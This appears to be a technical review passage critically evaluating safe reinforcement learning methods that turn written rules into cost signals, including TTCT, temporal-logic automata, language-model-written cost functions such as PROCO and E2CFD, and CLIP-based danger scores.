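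$$\hat c_t=\text{sigmoid}\big(F^c(e_tH_t,\,L)\big),\qquad e_t=\text{sigmoid}(\text{sim}_t(\tau,y)).$$

$F^c$ is a small network with a sigmoid that keeps its output between 0 and 1. Another small network predicts a total cost $\hat C(y)$ from the rule alone. Training minimises the squared difference between this total and the sum of the costs before the violation. In the table, that sum is 0.66. If the predicted total were 0.60, the loss would be 0.06² = 0.0036.

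This comparison uses two predictions and no measurement of risk. Five step costs of 0.12 each would match a total of 0.60 without showing which step was dangerous. If lava steps get higher costs, the difference must come from the embeddings, which already reflect how close a trajectory is to a violation.

Three plotted trajectories are the direct evidence that the method assigns costs to the right steps. Under a rule against touching lava more than eight times, the cost was highest at the eighth touch, when one more would break the rule. Under the lava-then-grass rule, the cost rose when the agent touched lava, and small costs grew again as the agent crossed plain floor towards the grass.

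The third trajectory, with 20 health points, is less clear. Lava at steps 13 and 14 had a higher cost than grass at steps 3 to 5, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the greater damage from lava. But the agent also had fewer points left by then, so a grass tile at that stage might have had a higher cost too.

During policy training, frozen copies of both encoders supply the cost, so updates to the policy can't change it. Trainable copies give the policy a summary of its history, which it needs to follow a rule such as avoiding grass after touching lava.

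### What the accuracy figures measure

To collect training data, Dong and colleagues let an agent act at random. A text descriptor then analysed the trajectories and produced sentences from templates. To match "Do not cross lava more than five times" with the right trajectories, a program has to count lava steps, just as a hand-written cost function would. TTCT removes the hand-written cost function from policy training, but labelling the data still requires much of the same knowledge.

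That could still save labour if TTCT could handle rules outside its training data. The accuracy test doesn't show that it can, because Dong and colleagues split the pairs at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing. They had just over 200 rules and many trajectories, so nearly every rule in the test must also have appeared in training.

On this test, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen violating pair has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen harmless one 98% of the time. At the best threshold, accuracy was 0.98, recall 0.982, precision 0.808 and F1 0.887.

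These figures also reveal how common violations were. If a share $p$ of the tested pairs were violations, TTCT missed $0.018p$ and raised false alarms on $0.982p\,(1/0.808-1)\approx0.233p$. Together these errors make up 2% of all pairs, so

$$0.251\,p\approx0.02,\qquad p\approx 8\%.$$

A program that never flagged anything would therefore be 92% accurate. Almost one in five of TTCT's flags was false, and this share would grow as the agent learned to break the rules less often.

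The false-positive rate works out at about 2%, but it was measured on an easier task than the one in training. The test compared every trajectory in a batch with every rule in it, so many of the harmless pairs probably matched unrelated things, such as a trajectory about lava and a rule about water. During training, TTCT has to decide at every step whether the agent has broken one particular rule yet, even when the agent has touched lava seven times and the limit is eight. The published figures don't separate such near misses from easy cases. If the 2% rate applied at every step, a harmless episode of 200 steps would average four false alarms.

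### Safer policies, and why

There were four kinds of rules. Quantitative rules limit how often the agent may touch something, and sequential rules concern the order of events. Relational rules set a distance to keep from a hazard. Mathematical rules describe gains and losses of health points and leave the agent to work out how much health it can safely lose.

Dong and colleagues trained agents on Hazard-World-Grid and SafetyGoal with three algorithms: PPO-Lagrangian; CPPO-PID, which damps swings in the multiplier; and FOCOPS, which computes an ideal update and then fits the policy network to it. The table gives the share of episodes with a violation, with the average reward in brackets.

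| Task and algorithm | Hand-written cost | TTCT | TTCT without cost spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 61% (2.71) | 28% (2.70) | 56% (2.57) |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 40% (2.00) | 28% (2.01) | 52% (2.00) |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 58% (1.53) | 48% (1.52) | 43% (0.79) |
| SafetyGoal, PPO-Lagrangian | 26% (0.22) | 19% (0.23) | 35% (−0.62) |
| SafetyGoal, CPPO-PID | 35% (0.35) | 11% (0.36) | 29% (−0.08) |
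| SafetyGoal, FOCOPS | 41% (−0.63) | 10% (0.02) | 23% (−0.63) |

TTCT had fewer violations than the hand-written cost in all six settings. The claim of a rate up to four times lower comes from the last row, and the ratio in the other rows is between 1.2 and 3.2. The last row's ratio is high partly because the hand-written cost worked poorly there. FOCOPS agents trained with it broke the rules more often than plain PPO agents, which ignored the rules and broke them in 32% of SafetyGoal episodes.

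Without cost spreading, TTCT's agents broke the rules in 40% of episodes on average, compared with 44% for the hand-written cost and 24% for the full method. So TTCT's verdicts alone were about as useful as the hand-written cost, though several of these agents earned much less reward. The verdicts can't be more correct than the hand-written check, because that check defines what counts as a violation. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from denser feedback.

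Spreading also increases the total cost, which complicates this explanation. The sigmoid never outputs exactly zero, and 200 harmless steps with a cost of 0.02 each would add up to 4, as much as four real violations. The multiplier would rise, and the agent might become safer just because its budget was effectively smaller. The rewards are some evidence against this, since agents trained with full TTCT were never more than 0.01 below those trained with the hand-written cost in any setting.

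A fairer test would also spread the hand-written cost across steps. For the rule with 20 health points, a program could assign 0.15 to each lava step and 0.10 to each grass step. Dong and colleagues compared TTCT only with a hand-written cost that arrives at the moment of violation, so their results support spreading costs but don't show that doing so requires a language model.

It is also unclear how much TTCT's agents relied on the hand-written check to learn. According to the appendix, training with inferred costs doesn't use this check. But the environment has to detect when an agent breaks a rule, because it then ends the episode. If it used the hand-written check for this during training, the agents could also have learned about violations from the reward they lost when episodes ended early.

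Dong and colleagues tracked violations of three kinds of rule separately in their CPPO-PID experiments. The full method had the fewest violations of each kind, so its advantage doesn't depend on one easy kind. However, they don't report recall or precision for each kind, so TTCT may still be better at recognising the order of events than at adding up health points.

### Transfer, speed and length

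To test transfer, Dong and colleagues applied the TTCT trained on Hazard-World-Grid, unchanged, to LavaWall, where the agent must find the one gap in a randomly placed wall of lava. The violation rate was about as low as with a hand-written cost. This is evidence that TTCT works in a new layout. But the training grid also contained lava, and avoiding lava doesn't depend on the agent's history, so LavaWall doesn't test transfer to a new hazard or to a new rule about a sequence.

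TTCT takes much less compute than querying a generative model at every step. On a V100 graphics processor, encoding a trajectory of 100 steps took about 10 milliseconds in batches of 64. Re-encoding the trajectory at each of a million steps would take less than three hours. Because the transformer is causal, a single pass after each episode could provide the similarities for all its steps. For 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, this would take under two minutes.

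Dong and colleagues could replace BERT, their text encoder, with GPT-2 or a smaller transformer with 25 million parameters. Long trajectories limit the method more. As trajectories got longer, the AUC first improved and then fell slightly, which they attribute to the trajectory encoder's difficulty in capturing the whole sequence. They set the trajectory length to 200 steps. But one of their examples of a useful rule forbids staying in a gas-filled area for more than five minutes, which would be 3,000 steps at ten steps per second.

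### Rules as temporal logic

A rule can also be written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about how events unfold over time. Its main operators are $G$ (always), $F$ (eventually), $X$ (at the next step) and $U$ (until). The lava-then-grass rule becomes

$$G\,(\text{lava}\rightarrow G\,\neg\text{grass}),$$

which means that whenever the agent is on lava, it must never be on grass from then on.

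A standard program can compile the formula into an automaton, a small machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events occur. This one needs three states: no lava yet, lava touched, and rule broken. In the six-step example, it changes state only at steps 4 and 6. A limit of eight lava touches would need ten states, one for each count from zero to eight and one for a violation. Unlike TTCT's encoder, the automaton doesn't become less accurate on longer trajectories, because it stores only what the rule requires.

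*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses such automata to calculate costs for a version of PPO-Lagrangian. The method, PPO-LTL, adds a weighted cost when an automaton detects a violation. In the driving experiments, the policy also received the automaton's state, which showed which part of a rule was in force. The formulas were part of the set-up, and no language model translated them from ordinary sentences.

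In the driving simulator CARLA, one version of PPO-LTL had a collision rate of 0.143 ± 0.110, compared with 0.233 ± 0.089 for ordinary PPO-Lagrangian. Each figure comes from three random seeds, and the ranges overlap. Another version, with a looser cost limit, completed 23.6% of its routes, compared with 7.7% for PPO-Lagrangian. But a variant whose cost covered only collisions, with no temporal rules, completed 26.9% on average, though its results varied very widely.

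The results from a second environment, in which a robot had to visit or avoid coloured zones in a given order, provide even less evidence about temporal rules. Zhang and colleagues report a violation cost of 56.98 for PPO-Lagrangian but no comparable figure for PPO-LTL. The benefit to safety therefore remains uncertain, though the method added little training time, 4% with the zones and about 1% in CARLA.

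### Can a language model write the formula?

Translating a sentence into a valid formula is much easier than preserving its meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system whose formulas were well-formed in 93.7% of cases but matched the intended meaning in only 27.8%. General models did worse on the same test, with 14.7% for GPT-4o and 15.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet after five examples. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are probably a poor guide to newer models.

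Restricting a model's output to valid formulas and giving it similar translations as examples can make it much more accurate. In *LTLGuard* (2026), these two measures raised the share of correct answers from Mistral-Nemo, a model with 12 billion parameters, from 31.4% to 67.1%.

Another difficulty is grounding, or connecting the words in a rule to specific things in the environment. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) tested the whole process on three sets of tasks, including traffic lights and a warehouse. Accuracy ranged from 26.2% to 60.1%, and most of the loss in accuracy came from poor grounding.

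By contrast, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, report near-perfect translation by Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. They asked it for reward machines, which are automata that also give rewards for progress. *ARM-FM* (2025) had done the same with other models. In 114 of 120 runs, Gemma's machine was equivalent to one written by experts. The other six were malformed, which a program can detect. When Gemma received the experts' list of basic facts, such as "the agent is at a red triangle", all 120 machines were correct.

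Parac and colleagues' 12 tasks were short commands about a few known objects, such as visiting a red, a blue and a green object in order while avoiding triangles. Most rules in Hazard-World-Grid are similar, so translation may already be reliable enough for rules of that kind. Requirements for real systems are longer and less explicit. Parac and colleagues also trained their policies with the experts' machines and on rewards, so their experiments don't show how a translated rule performs as a cost.

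The type of error matters as much as its frequency. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) sorts the errors in failed translations, and some translations had more than one. In 32 cases the formula left out part of the requirement, and in 23 it could be true even when the system violated the requirement. A formula with the second error would miss real violations if it were used as a cost.

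Other mistakes would cause false alarms. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which uses 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, describes a model that treated "unless" as a negation instead of "until a condition occurs". Take the rule "Don't step on grass unless you have crossed water." The correct formula forbids grass until the agent reaches water. The mistaken formula $G(\neg\text{water}\rightarrow\neg\text{grass})$ forbids grass whenever the agent is not on water. No tile is both grass and water, so it forbids grass for the whole episode.

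A wrong formula gives wrong costs in every episode with that rule, but it's easier to find than an error in TTCT's embeddings. Someone who knows LTL can read the formula, and anyone can run it on a few trajectories where the correct verdict is obvious. A set of 200 rules needs 200 such checks before training, and they remain valid however the policy changes.

The automaton still depends on correct labels for events such as touching lava. If a false label puts it in the "lava touched" state, it forbids grass for the rest of the episode. With a false-positive rate of 2% per step, the chance of at least one false label in 100 steps is 87%.

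Parac and colleagues measured this effect by flipping 2% of the labels in a grid world. With ordinary tracking, success fell from at least 95% with reliable labels to 55% on a task about the order of objects and 70% on a task with a safety rule. A method that tracks the probability of each state kept success at 79% and 85% on the same two tasks.

For the lava-then-grass rule, suppose 5% of steps are on lava and the labels have 98% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. After one lava label, the probability that the agent touched lava is 0.049/(0.049 + 0.019), or about 72%. A later step onto grass could then have a cost of 0.72 instead of 1. This reduces the effect of a false label, but a real violation would also have a cost of only 0.72.

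## Can a language model write the cost function as a program?

An automaton for a written rule is a small program that people can check before training starts. For rules about distances, speeds or forces, the program can be ordinary code. The language model reads the rule and a description of each state variable, then writes a function that takes a state and returns a cost. Training then computes costs with this function alone.

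For the rule "Stay at least 0.3 metres away from every hazard", a model that knows the positions of the robot and the hazards might write this in Python:

```python
from math import dist

def cost(robot, hazards):
    for hazard in hazards:
        if dist(robot, hazard) < 0.3:
            return 1
    return 0
```

The code runs and looks right, but it measures the distance to each hazard's centre rather than its edge. If a hazard is a disc with a radius of 0.2 metres, the rule forbids everything within 0.5 metres of the centre, but the function flags only the inner 0.3 metres, which is 0.3²/0.5², or 36%, of the forbidden area. A policy could cross the outer ring with zero cost, however long it trained. Adding the hazard's radius to the distance limit would fix this.

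### A few queries instead of millions

SMALL could need 20 million judgments from a language model in a single training run. A generated cost function needs the model only before training and then takes almost no compute to run. PROCO, a method described below, allows the model ten attempts at writing the function. All ten took 12 minutes, and the other stages of training took about two and a half hours.

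People can read a cost function written as code, run it on states where they know the answer, and change a limit themselves. If the cost comes from an embedding or a language model's verdict, they can only test the outputs. However, a mistake in code produces the same error every time, which makes it easy for a policy to exploit.

The main restriction is that the state variables must contain the information the rule needs. A simple function can compare a distance with 0.3 but can't find a hazard in raw pixels. Someone also has to tell the model what each variable means. This description replaces the text descriptor of the earlier methods and needs to be written only once for each environment.

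### Code that runs and code that is right

*An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (2025) reports how often reward functions written by GPT-4o failed to run in a simulation of trucks that save fuel by driving in convoys. Of 600 functions, 55 failed, 34 of them because they used undefined variables. When the model first had to answer questions about the simulator's code, only four of 600 failed, all because of syntax errors.

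Those figures don't measure whether a function rewards the right behaviour. In one task, the model was instructed to ignore time, but the best of its first functions still included a term for time. A cost function with a mistake like this would also run normally and give wrong costs throughout training.

*Don't Do That!* (Seffo, Djuhera et al., 2025) tested generated constraints by their effect on a robot's route. Its system, STPR, uses a path planner instead of reinforcement learning. The language model writes a function that returns "True" for every forbidden point in a simulated house. A program samples points from the forbidden region and treats them as obstacles, and a standard search algorithm looks for a route around them.

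The four rules concerned a security camera's field of view, a hidden hole, an animal in the kitchen and the heat of a fireplace. The planner gave the right result in all ten runs of each scenario when it used functions written by Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-4o and o3-mini, which had to draw a route directly on an annotated map, always avoided the hole but succeeded at most once in ten runs on each of the other rules.

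These scores come from a lenient test. In the camera and kitchen scenarios, no permitted route existed and the planner succeeded by reporting this, so a cost function that forbade the whole house would also have passed. For the fireplace, the user supplied the heat intensity, the rate at which it falls with distance and the safe limit, so the model only had to combine them. Ten successes out of ten are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

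Seffo and colleagues also compared six language models and found that each worked either every time or never. The smallest, with one billion parameters, failed in all four scenarios. A code model with 34 billion parameters succeeded after they changed the prompt so that the model would include missing imports. The planner returned forbidden routes in the camera and fireplace scenarios with 100 sampled points per obstacle instead of 1,000, so even a correct function can fail if the system checks too few points.

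*LAMARL* (2025) adds a review in which the language model checks whether its reward function covers every important sub-goal. This could catch a forgotten hazard, but it is less likely to catch the confusion between a hazard's centre and its edge, because the model may misread the state variables in the same way when reviewing the function as when writing it.

### E2CFD: choosing a function by training on it

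Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind SMALL, believe their *E2CFD* was the first method to use a language model to design costs for safe reinforcement learning. The language model writes several candidate cost functions from a description of the task, the safety requirement and the code of the original reward and cost. People add rough candidates of their own. A program then discards code with syntax errors, and a person rejects functions that clearly contradict the requirement.

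The next step is fast performance evaluation. E2CFD adds a candidate to the reward as a penalty, trains an agent with an ordinary algorithm for a fixed number of early rounds, and scores the resulting policy. With $s_i$ for the normalised score of candidate $f_i$, the combined function is

$$f^w=\sum_i s_i f_i .$$

E2CFD weights each candidate's penalty by its score, so if two candidates have scores of 0.75 and 0.25 and give penalties of 2 and 4 in some state, the combined penalty is 2.5. E2CFD tests the combined function in the same way and shows the best function so far to the language model, which writes new candidates. This method puts the penalty back into the reward, an approach Yang and colleagues had criticised. The search can find a suitable size for the penalty, but no multiplier adjusts it during training.

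Wang, Ma and colleagues tested E2CFD on one task, in which a small robot had to reach a goal on a plane with fixed hazards. Training lasted a million steps, with three random seeds. The baselines were plain PPO and five safe algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and FOCOPS. With a cost budget of 10, all but one of the safe algorithms stayed within the budget, and E2CFD had the lowest cost. With a budget of zero, E2CFD came closest to avoiding violations.

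They also tried two scoring functions, A and B, both written by the language model, and evaluated candidates either early or late in training.

| Version | Episodes that reached the goal | Hazard exposures per episode | Training time relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 100% | 0.220 | 1.00 |
| Score A, late evaluation | 100% | 0.000 | 1.60 |
| Score A, early evaluation | 100% | 0.023 | 1.08 |
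| Score B, late evaluation | 86.7% | 0.013 | 1.79 |
| Score B, early evaluation | 100% | 0.039 | 1.11 |

Early evaluation saved most of the extra time and led to slightly more exposures. But an overhead of 8% allows little search. If each trial took 2% of a full training run, there would be time for only four.

The score also depends on information about true safety. In one version, it equals the agent's reward if the true cost is within the budget, and a large negative number otherwise. A language model can write this formula, but the true cost has to come from a hand-written function or a count of hazard contacts. E2CFD therefore improves on an existing cost. Without one, people would have to count the violations in every trial, which they could do only after the agents had committed them.

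E2CFD did better than the best human-designed cost functions for this task, but people had also written some of its starting candidates, so the comparison doesn't show how much the language model contributed. The experiments also don't show how the final function would perform with hazards in new places.

Repeated training is still the main computational burden in more recent searches for reward functions. *RF-Agent* (2026), which explores possible functions as branches of a tree, lists it as a limitation. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) removed the need for a preset performance measure, but the average function still failed, so a developer needs several runs to find a good one. A bad reward function usually shows up as poor performance, but a bad cost function is harder to notice because an agent with no inferred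 violations looks successful.

### States from which a violation is unavoidable

Agents in E2CFD learn by breaking the rule in a simulator. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, by Ruiqi Xue, Lei Yuan and colleagues, presents PROCO, a method for situations where breaking the rule is too dangerous. Its agent learns entirely from stored data with few or no violations. Such data are common, because people who operate a robot usually step in before it hits something.

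The records then include states that are safe at the moment but lead to a violation whatever the agent does. For example, a robot moving at 1 metre per second towards a wall in a narrow corridor can slow down by at most 1 metre per second every second, so it needs half a metre to stop. At 0.4 metres from the wall, it hasn't broken any rule, but it can no longer avoid a collision. If a person stopped the robot at that point, the data contain the approach but not the crash.

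Xue and colleagues call such states infeasible. To find them, they give each state $s$ a number $h(s)$ that is positive if the state breaks the rule and zero or negative otherwise. The value of a state is the worst $h$ on the path ahead under the best possible policy:

$$V(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t}\,h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s .$$

If the value is positive, every policy eventually breaks the rule. In practice, training estimates a discounted version of this value. With $h=1$ for violations and $h=-1$ for other states, a state from which a violation within $k$ steps is unavoidable has a discounted value of at least $-1+2\gamma^k$. This bound is positive for $k$ up to 6 at a discount factor of 0.9, and up to 68 at 0.99.

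Without violations in the data, $h$ is −1 everywhere and no state looks infeasible. PROCO therefore simulates them. It trains seven neural networks on the stored data to predict the next state and keeps the best five. Starting from a stored state, it picks an action from the current policy, adds some noise and predicts the next state with each network. If the generated cost function flags any of the five predictions, the step counts as a violation. PROCO discards simulated paths without violations and learns the task reward only from real data.

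The language model also has to write a function that is stricter than the rule. In the corridor, the braking robot would hit the wall after 0.55 seconds, but it would come within 0.3 metres of the wall after 0.11 seconds. If the function flags everything within 0.3 metres, the networks need to predict only a fifth as far ahead, so their errors have less time to build up. PROCO normally predicts one step ahead. When it predicted five, its average cost was more than seven times as high, mainly because its predictions for the navigation tasks were poor.

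### When PROCO accepts a function

The prompt contains the rule, a description of the observations and the instruction to be "a little more conservative". PROCO then tests the function the model writes. If there is a small set of known violations, the function has to flag every sample in it. It also has to flag between 10% and 30% of the known safe data. If the function fails either test, the model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times. If no attempt passes, PROCO uses the one that came closest.

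In one task, a robot pushes a box and must stay 0.3 metres away from hazards and avoid touching pillars. Its radar gives a reading of $(3-d)/3$ for an object $d$ metres away. The description explains this formula and also warns that the reading never reaches the value for zero distance, because objects have a physical size. This is the information that was missing from the example at the start of the section. OpenAI's o4-mini needed three attempts:

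| Attempt | Flags hazards within | Flags pillars within | Safe data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
| 3 | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | 10–30% (accepted) |

The accepted function forbids 2.25 times as much area around each hazard as the rule does. With PPO-Lagrangian, so many false alarms would use up any ordinary budget. But the three main algorithms that Xue and colleagues combined with PROCO use the function to identify infeasible states and don't have to keep the number of flags within a budget.

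Known violations revealed a different problem in a task where a walking robot must stay below a speed of 2.3415. The model had translated the rule correctly, but the observation contains the speed at the end of a step, whereas the true cost depends on the speed during the step. Nobody could have found this mismatch by reading the code. The first function flagged speeds within 5% of the limit and caught only 98 of 100 violations. A margin of 10% caught 99, and the model then increased it to 15%.

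### Safer policies that achieve less

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three algorithms that learn safe policies from stored data and tested it on 17 simulated tasks, 12 involving navigation and five involving speed limits. They removed all violations from the training data but set aside 100 per task to check the cost functions. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the lowest total in the data and 1 is the highest. They divided costs by 10 and counted a policy as safe if the result was 1 or below, which allows a total cost of up to 10 per episode.

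| Algorithm | Reward alone | Cost alone | Safe tasks alone | Reward with PROCO | Cost with PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |

Safe data alone don't produce safe policies. Even an agent that imitated the stored actions had an average cost of 4.44 and was not safe on any task. PROCO greatly reduced costs, but it also lowered the reward by between half and almost three quarters. With FISOR, the reward was below 0.1 on nine of the 17 tasks, so some of the safety may come from robots that hardly do anything useful.

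PROCO was less effective with three algorithms that use a cost limit. Average costs fell, but only to between about 3 and 4.3, and none of these combinations was safe on more than four tasks.

Removing or changing parts of PROCO with FISOR gave these averages, again with three random seeds:

| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full method with o4-mini | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model | 0.14 | 0.61 |
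| DeepSeek R1 as the language model | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| Prompt without "expert Python coder" | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| No instruction to be stricter | 0.17 | 1.51 |
| No tests or feedback on the function | 0.15 | 1.45 |
| No simulated violations | 0.19 | 1.27 |

Telling the model to be stricter than the rule affected the results, but telling it that it was an expert had little effect. More rounds of feedback lowered the average cost, from 1.35 with one round to 0.90 with up to five and 0.60 with up to ten. A developer therefore gains more from testing the function repeatedly than from switching between o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

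### What the acceptance test can miss

Every flag on known safe data is a false alarm, so the upper limit of 30% keeps the function from forbidding nearly everything. The lower limit of 10% is meant to make the function cautious, but it can reach 10% by flagging the wrong states. Suppose the model left the pillars out of the function for the box-pushing task and widened the margin around hazards instead. The function could flag 20% of the safe data and pass, yet assign zero cost when the robot touches a pillar. Safe data can't reveal this mistake because they contain no contact with pillars.

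Only known violations can reveal whether a cost function misses violations. If a function catches 100 randomly chosen violations, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of violations of the same kind. This bound is somewhat optimistic for PROCO, because the model has up to ten attempts at the same 100 samples. The trained policy may also break the rule in ways that don't appear in those samples.

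The experiments don't test functions on safe data alone, which is the only data available when nobody has recorded any violations. The closest version has no tests, and it was safe on eight tasks instead of 15. Testing on safe data would probably fall somewhere in between, since it would at least correct functions that are far too lax.

Some evidence suggests that the accepted functions missed little. Xue and colleagues compared PROCO with a FISOR model trained on many real violations, and found almost no states that PROCO classified as safe and the FISOR model classified as infeasible. But PROCO had used the 100 known violations in this comparison too.

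They also prove that if the original algorithm judges a stored state infeasible, adding PROCO never makes that state look feasible, however inaccurate the next-state predictions are. With only safe data, the original algorithm recognises hardly any infeasible states, so this guarantee offers little protection when the cost function misses a violation.

Developers without recorded violations could test the cost function on invented ones. The function accepts any list of numbers, so they could write radar readings for a robot next to a pillar and check that it returns 1. A few such tests for each part of the rule would catch the missing check for pillars. But finding the problem with the walking robot required data from real violations, because invented observations can't show how the recorded speed differs from the speed during a step.

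## Can models that read images warn of a hazard before it happens?

PROCO's cost functions can use only the simulator's state variables. A camera image often contains more information, including objects that nobody thought to list. Vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together, can score how well an image matches a sentence about danger. They take the image directly as input, so they don't need a text descriptor.

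In common driving simulators, the cost stays at zero until the car hits something, but an image from a second earlier may already show the barrier getting closer. A danger score that rose before each collision would give the agent feedback sooner, much as TTCT does by spreading cost over earlier steps.

Samuel Tetteh and Cody Fleming of Iowa State University wrote three papers on this idea in 2026, and their conclusions changed. In June, they claimed in *Seeing Before Colliding* that the danger score rises before collisions. In September, they looked for such a rise in 360 episodes and found none (*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*). In October, they argued in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* that the score mainly measures how much a picture resembles the scene described in the captions.

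### How CLIP scores a picture

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together so that a picture and its caption have similar embeddings. Tetteh and Fleming keep CLIP frozen while the agent learns. The policy acts on the usual list of numbers and never receives the picture.

For each environment, Tetteh and Fleming wrote four captions about safe driving and four about danger. In the racing simulator, one safe caption is "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely", and one danger caption is "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". With $u^+$ and $u^-$ for a picture's average cosine similarity to the safe and danger captions, the safe score and the danger score are

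$$r^{\text{vlm}}=\frac{1+u^+}{2},\qquad c^{\text{vlm}}=\frac{1+u^-}{2}.$$

The margin $m=u^+-u^-$ is positive when the picture fits the safe captions better. It also determines a confidence between 0 and 1,

$$\kappa=\big|\,2\,\sigma(100\,m)-1\,\big|,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Average similarities of 0.27 and 0.245, which are typical of the racing simulator, give a safe score of 0.635, a danger score of about 0.62 and a margin of 0.025. The confidence is then about 0.85.

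Over almost 180,000 steps in the racing simulator, the danger score averaged 0.626, with a standard deviation of only 0.0065. It never fell below 0.59, even when the track ahead was clear, so a score of 0.62 doesn't mean a 62% chance of a crash.

Scoring is fast, because CLIP encodes the captions only once and needs about 7 milliseconds per picture on an A100 graphics processor. Scoring every fourth frame added 6.5% to training time in the racing simulator. In another simulator, where ordinary training doesn't draw pictures, training with scoring took about 4.5 times as long.

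### Reward, cost or multiplier

A danger score can enter training in several places. *VLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) used CLIP in the reward of a driving agent, together with terms for the state of the vehicle, and set no cost budget. Tetteh and Fleming's method, VLM-Safe-RL, extends PPO-Lagrangian in two places. It adds a bonus to the reward at each step,

$$\tilde r_t=r_t+0.1\,\kappa_t\,r^{\text{vlm}}_t,$$

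and it adds a small term to the excess cost that drives the Lagrange multiplier,

$$g=(\hat J_C-H)+\eta_2\,(\bar c^{\text{vlm}}-\tau).$$

Here $\hat J_C$ is the measured cost per episode, $H$ is the budget of 25, and $\bar c^{\text{vlm}}$ is the average danger score over a round of training. The weight $\eta_2$ is normally 0.01, and the reference level $\tau$ is 0.5.

The simulator still supplies the cost in these experiments, so CLIP supplements a hand-written cost, whereas the language models in PPO-CP and SMALL replaced one. Good results would show that the image adds useful information, but not that training could work without the hand-written cost.

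The bonus also barely distinguishes safe pictures from dangerous ones. The confidence formula takes an absolute value, so a picture that fits the danger captions better by 0.025 gets the same confidence, 0.85, as one that fits the safe captions better by that amount. Swapping the two similarities in the example only reduces the bonus from 0.054 to 0.053. In practice, the agent receives nearly the same small bonus at every step.

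In June, Tetteh and Fleming also tried adding the danger score to the cost. On the hardest racing track, an agent trained this way with CPO had a cost above 100 in 20% of its episodes, compared with 13% without CLIP. The size of the score may explain the failure. A score of 0.62 at each of 1,000 steps adds up to 620, so at any weight above about 0.04 the score alone would exceed a budget of 25, even if the car never touched anything.

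### What the June paper claimed

*Seeing Before Colliding* gives one piece of direct evidence for an early warning, a plot of a single episode on FormulaOne-L2, the hardest racing track. The danger score rises several steps before the simulator records a collision, but a score that fluctuates will sometimes do this by chance. Tetteh and Fleming also report a rank correlation of 0.19 between the danger score and the probability of a collision, which is weak even if all the pictures were taken beforehand.

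They also supported the claim with training results. The multiplier seemed to rise faster when its update included the danger score. On FormulaOne-L2, the full method had a return of 31.8 and a cost of 22.5, and they described it as the only method that achieved a substantial return while keeping most runs within the budget. On the Medium level of MetaDrive, a traffic simulator, the full method reduced the share of episodes with very high costs from 41% to 26%.

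The September paper does not cite or explicitly withdraw the June paper. However, several FormulaOne figures are identical in both, including final costs of 30.5, 40.2 and 40.7 for three versions of the method. At least part of the September paper is therefore a new analysis of the same training runs. Its conclusions contradict the main claim from June and rest on far more evidence, so they should replace it. The October paper cites and builds on the September one. The same two people wrote all three papers, so none is an independent check on the others.

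### No rise before contact

In September, Tetteh and Fleming tested for advance warning of contact on FormulaOne-L2, using 180 episodes from policies trained with CLIP and 180 from policies trained without it. For each step without contact, they recorded whether contact followed within 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps (40 steps are 1.6 seconds in this simulator). They calculated the AUC, which is above 0.5 if a score tends to be higher before contact.

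The AUC of the danger score was between 0.20 and 0.45, depending on the horizon and the policies, so the score tended to be lower before contact, the opposite of the June claim. Adjusting for differences between episodes brought the values closer to 0.5, but all stayed below it. Even the step number predicted contact better, with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.61, because contacts tend to happen late in an episode.

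CLIP was somewhat better at recognising a collision in progress. After Tetteh and Fleming adjusted the confidence formula to the simulator, CLIP's AUC for current contact was 0.78 on FormulaOne-L2. In June, they presented this figure as the result of a held-out test of danger prediction. In September, they explained that the figure is for current contact and that they had fitted and tested the formula on the same 25,000 frames.

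The adjusted confidence would still make a poor cost. Only 269 of the frames showed contact. At a threshold of 0.2, recall was 87% but precision was below 13%, or more than 60 false alarms per episode, so even a perfectly safe policy would exceed a budget of 25.

### Why the multiplier hardly changed

With an average danger score of 0.624, the new term in the multiplier's update is 0.01 × (0.624 − 0.5) = 0.00124. The multiplier stops moving when the total $g$ is zero, which happens at a cost of

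$$\hat J_C=H+\eta_2(\tau-\bar c^{\text{vlm}})=25-0.00124 .$$

CLIP thus tightened the budget by about a thousandth of one contact. Across 8,572 rounds in 189 training runs, the term never exceeded 0.005, while the typical gap between cost and budget was 15.2. Tetteh and Fleming then recalculated the multiplier without the term in every run, and it never changed by more than 0.00036. The results also didn't support the faster rise they had reported in June. The average multipliers with and without the term differed by at most 0.029, and which was higher varied between runs.

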